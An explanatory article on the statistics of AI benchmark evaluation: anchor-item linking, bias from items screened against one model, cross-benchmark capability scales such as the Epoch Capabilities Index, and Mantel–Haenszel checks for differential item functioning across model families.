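With only three anchors, an error of 0.3 in one item's difficulty moves every converted score by 0.1. Kolen and Brennan's textbook *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking* recommends that anchors make up at least a fifth of a test of 40 or more items, though 30 anchors may be enough for a very long test. The usual advice is also that the anchors should match the full test in content mix and have a similar average difficulty, and that their wording and rough position should stay the same each time. For AI models, the instructions, grader and software need to stay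 the same too. An anchor that leaks into training data becomes easier for newer models and makes them look more able than they are.

Evaluators can also link tests through shared test-takers, since models can answer every item in a large pool, which people can rarely do. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) calibrates a benchmark in separate parts, then adjusts the scales so that the same models have the same average and spread of ability on each part.

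In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues use anchor items to add new benchmarks to an existing scale. They first calibrate a base set of benchmarks together, then estimate the item values of each new benchmark while keeping the earlier values fixed. This keeps old and new scores comparable, but any bias in the first anchors carries over to every benchmark added later.

### Anchors that one model was selected to fail

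For a fair comparison, evaluators must choose the anchor items without using answers from any model they want to compare. Answers from closely related models also bias the comparison, to the extent that those models share weaknesses with the ones being compared.

The invented model from the discussion of IRT has an ability of 0 and passes half the items of difficulty 0, but only 39% of those it failed in screening. Suppose an evaluator uses those failed items as anchors. Their difficulty is 0 on the old scale, which was calibrated on a broad group of models. The evaluator then calibrates a new test on models from the first model's family, which have an average ability of 0 and share its weaknesses. These models also pass only 39% of the anchors, so the anchors get a difficulty of 0.43 on the new scale.

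The anchors' average difficulty is 0.43 higher on the new scale, so the linking subtracts 0.43 from every ability and difficulty measured on the new test, when the correct shift is zero. The family gets an ability of −0.43 instead of 0, and so does an equally able, unrelated model that later takes only the new items. Adding more anchors chosen in the same way would make the estimated shift more precise but would not correct it. The error would be much larger if the linking used the screening answers, because the first model failed every anchor.

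Anchors can be biased even if the evaluator doesn't select failures. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps an anchor if at least one model in a reference panel passes it between 20% and 80% of the time, which ensures that the items are informative. But if a strong model in the panel passes an item only half the time, the item is probably unusually hard for that model, and if a weak model passes an item half the time, the item is probably unusually easy for it. The rule can therefore make the panel's models look closer in ability than they are.

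### The common scale of Ho and colleagues

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links whole benchmarks instead of single items. It uses the two-parameter IRT formula to predict a model's score on a benchmark instead of its chance of answering an item correctly. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which corresponds to an item's discrimination.

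They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores. Models that took more than one benchmark link the benchmarks together. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, sets the zero and the unit of the scale, but the links don't depend on it. On this scale, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

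The formula assumes that a benchmark has the same difficulty for every model. A benchmark screened against one model violates this assumption because it is harder for that model than for others of equal capability. At least seven of the 38 benchmarks, including Adversarial NLI, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, used models or simpler programs to select items. But all seven came out before 2023, and the main analysis uses data from 2023 onward, so the direct penalty on the models it compares is probably small.

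A benchmark screened against a current model could cause a larger error. In an invented example, two equally capable models each take four benchmarks with a slope of 1, and both should score 50% on each. The fourth benchmark was screened against the first model, which scores 20% on it. If other models' results fix the difficulties, the fit puts the first model's capability 0.30 units too low, which is more than six months of progress at the rate above. With ten benchmarks instead of four, the error falls to 0.12.

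If most of the models that took the screened benchmark are relatives of the construction model, their low scores also make the benchmark look harder than it is. Unrelated models then get too much credit for ordinary scores on it. Ho and colleagues note a related problem in their own estimates, which probably overstate the difficulty of new benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet.

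They checked their results by using other benchmarks to set the zero and unit, and the estimates hardly changed. That check can't reveal a screening penalty, because it doesn't change the links between benchmarks. Comparing each model's actual scores with the predicted ones is more useful. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. An unusually low score from a construction model would also show up in this comparison, but the comparison couldn't distinguish a screening penalty from a real weakness. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) fits a separate curve for each benchmark and gives outlying scores less weight, which limits the effect of one unusually low score, whatever its cause.

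Ho and colleagues' method is also the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (Epoch AI's *Methodology*), so a penalty on either would change every other model's score. Suppose GPT-5 is 0.7 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the underlying scale and a third model is 1.0 above it. The third model should score 158.6. If a screened benchmark lowers GPT-5's estimate by 0.1 units, GPT-5 still scores 150, but the third model rises to 163.3.

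Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and unsaturated, according to its *FAQ*. The last criterion favors screened benchmarks, because screening is a common way to avoid saturation. The method behind Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* may offer a partial remedy. It keeps the general estimates of benchmark difficulty and slope but recalculates each model's capability from selected benchmarks, so Epoch AI could use it to score a model without the benchmarks screened against that model.

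### The Mantel–Haenszel test

Testing programs find biased items by looking for *differential item functioning* (DIF), which means that an item is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. The tutorial *Checking Equity* shows with real test data that two groups can have significantly different total scores even when no item is biased, so a gap in total scores isn't evidence of DIF.

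The Mantel–Haenszel test is a traditional way to detect DIF. It compares a *reference group* with a *focal group*, usually the one that may be at a disadvantage:

1. Sort the test-takers into levels by total score, so that each level contains people or models of similar ability.
2. At each level, make a 2×2 table of right and wrong answers to the item in the two groups.
3. Combine the tables into one odds ratio, called the common odds ratio.
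4. Convert the result to the scale used by ETS, a large American testing organization.

In an invented example, an evaluator suspects that an item is unfair to model family Y. The reference group is family X, and each family has 75 models.

| Total score | X right | X wrong | Y right | Y wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 16 | 3 | 27 |
| Middle | 15 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| High | 27 | 3 | 16 | 4 |

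Overall, 61% of X models and 39% of Y models get the item right, partly because X has more high-scoring models. At the middle level, where the two families have similar total scores, 60% of X models and 40% of Y models get it right.

If N is the number of models at a level, the common odds ratio is:

α = sum of (X right × Y wrong / N) / sum of (X wrong × Y right / N)

Here N is 50 at every level, and α is 8.82 / 3.92 = 2.25. For models with similar total scores, the odds of a right answer are 2.25 times as high in family X. On the ETS scale, negative values mean that the item is harder for the focal group:

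Δ = −2.35 × ln(α) = −1.91

*Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) gives the usual classes for the absolute value of Δ: below 1 is negligible (class A), 1 to 1.5 is moderate (class B), and 1.5 or more is large (class C). If the reference group has a 50% chance of success, the focal group has a chance of about 39% when Δ is −1 and about 35% when Δ is −1.5.

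The difference on the invented item is large enough for class C, but the full ETS rules also require statistical significance. Even with 150 models, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time, so the evaluator would need more models to be confident that the item is biased.

### Too few models and a biased matching score

Real evaluations often have far fewer models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) looked for DIF in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, by comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. Models from one company are also not independent test-takers, and running each one many times wouldn't increase the number of models.

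Small groups also leave some levels almost empty. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) used the Mantel–Haenszel test to check its anchors, and the test gave no result for about 32% of item-language combinations. When the study classified each item by its worst result, nearly all fell into class C. The paper attributes this to safety differences between languages that were much larger than the ETS thresholds were designed for.

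Selection creates a different problem, because the total score used for matching includes the suspect items. Suppose half of a test's items are harder for family Y by one unit of difficulty, and the rest are neutral. The true Δ on the biased items is −2.35. But these items also lower family Y's total scores, so matching on total score pairs family Y's models with less able models from other families. The measured Δ is then only about −1.2 on the biased items and about +1.2 on the neutral items, which appear to favor family Y.

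If every item is equally biased, the DIF analysis detects nothing, so a benchmark made up entirely of one model's failures could pass. Testing programs often remove flagged items from the matching score and repeat the analysis, which helps when only a minority of items are biased. For a heavily screened test, it is better to match models on separate anchor items chosen without using those models' answers.

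### Real weaknesses also produce DIF

Items can also show differential item functioning (DIF) because a model family is really worse at one of the skills the test measures. When Stewart and colleagues matched models on a single score for refusing harmful requests, they found 13 items on which OpenAI and Anthropic models differed. To avoid flagging items by chance, they simulated 5,000 sets of results without DIF and used the largest difference in each to set the threshold for flagging.

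They then computed separate scores for direct requests, requests embedded in longer text, and requests for copyrighted material. When they matched models within each type, only one item was still flagged. One explanation is that the single score combined different behaviors. For example, whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorized, not on how it treats dangerous requests. But the narrower scores could hide a developer's real weakness, because a weakness that affects a whole type of request lowers the score used for matching.

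Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, had far more models, from 1,823 to 5,000 on each of five benchmarks. They split the models' owners into two halves and used one half's models to find the items that differed least between five model families, after adjusting for several kinds of ability. They then scored the other half's models on those items, so no owner's models influenced the choice of items used to score them. Models from the same family could still appear in both halves.

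Overall rankings hardly changed, but many models with close scores swapped order. On four benchmarks, 31% to 47% of the pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped. The range was 11% to 25% when Zheng and Yang used the same number of random items of the same kinds and difficulties. On WinoGrande, the two rates were about the same. Models from the same family also swapped more often than with random items, so differences between families explain only part of the effect. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks.

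A DIF test needs groups chosen in advance, and we can't always tell from company names which models share weaknesses. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) places every model and item on a map. It then predicts a model's answer to an item from the distance between the two, the model's overall ability and the item's overall difficulty. This can show which items favor a particular model without first sorting the models into families.

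### Removing an item or reporting the difference

A DIF result alone justifies inspecting an item, but not removing it. If reviewers find a wrong answer key, a bad translation or a grader that rejects one family's way of writing correct answers, they should repair the item or remove it for every model. If the item is sound and belongs in the test, they should keep it and report that the item is harder for that family. Families differ less on Zheng and Yang's low-DIF items, but that alone does not make those items a better test, and Zheng and Yang warn against using their results to justify removing items.

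Removing every flagged item can create a new selection effect. If a model passes 70 of 100 items, and the evaluator removes ten that look unfair to its family, of which it passed two, its score rises from 70% to 75.6%. Some of those ten may have been flagged only because the family did badly on them by chance, and removing those inflates the score. To avoid this, evaluators can flag items using one set of models or runs and calculate scores from another. They can also publish the results both with and without the flagged items.

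Sometimes a check flags too many items to remove. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translated questions with the English originals and found significant DIF in an average of 48% of the items in MGSM (a set of school math problems) and 32% of those in MMLU. Removing them all would leave a much smaller test that might no longer cover the same material. Separate scores for each language would be more informative.

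Other researchers want to find these differences, so removing the items that show DIF would defeat their purpose. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues use DIF to learn about the strengths and weaknesses of chatbots that students use.

If an item is in the test only because one model failed it, the evaluator can leave it out when comparing that model with others, even if the item is sound, but keep it for checking whether the developer has fixed the fault. Leaving out one family at a time, as M-GATE did, can show how much such items affect a family's score. In a safety test, evaluators should still report the failure, because a dangerous answer can harm users even if no other model gives it.
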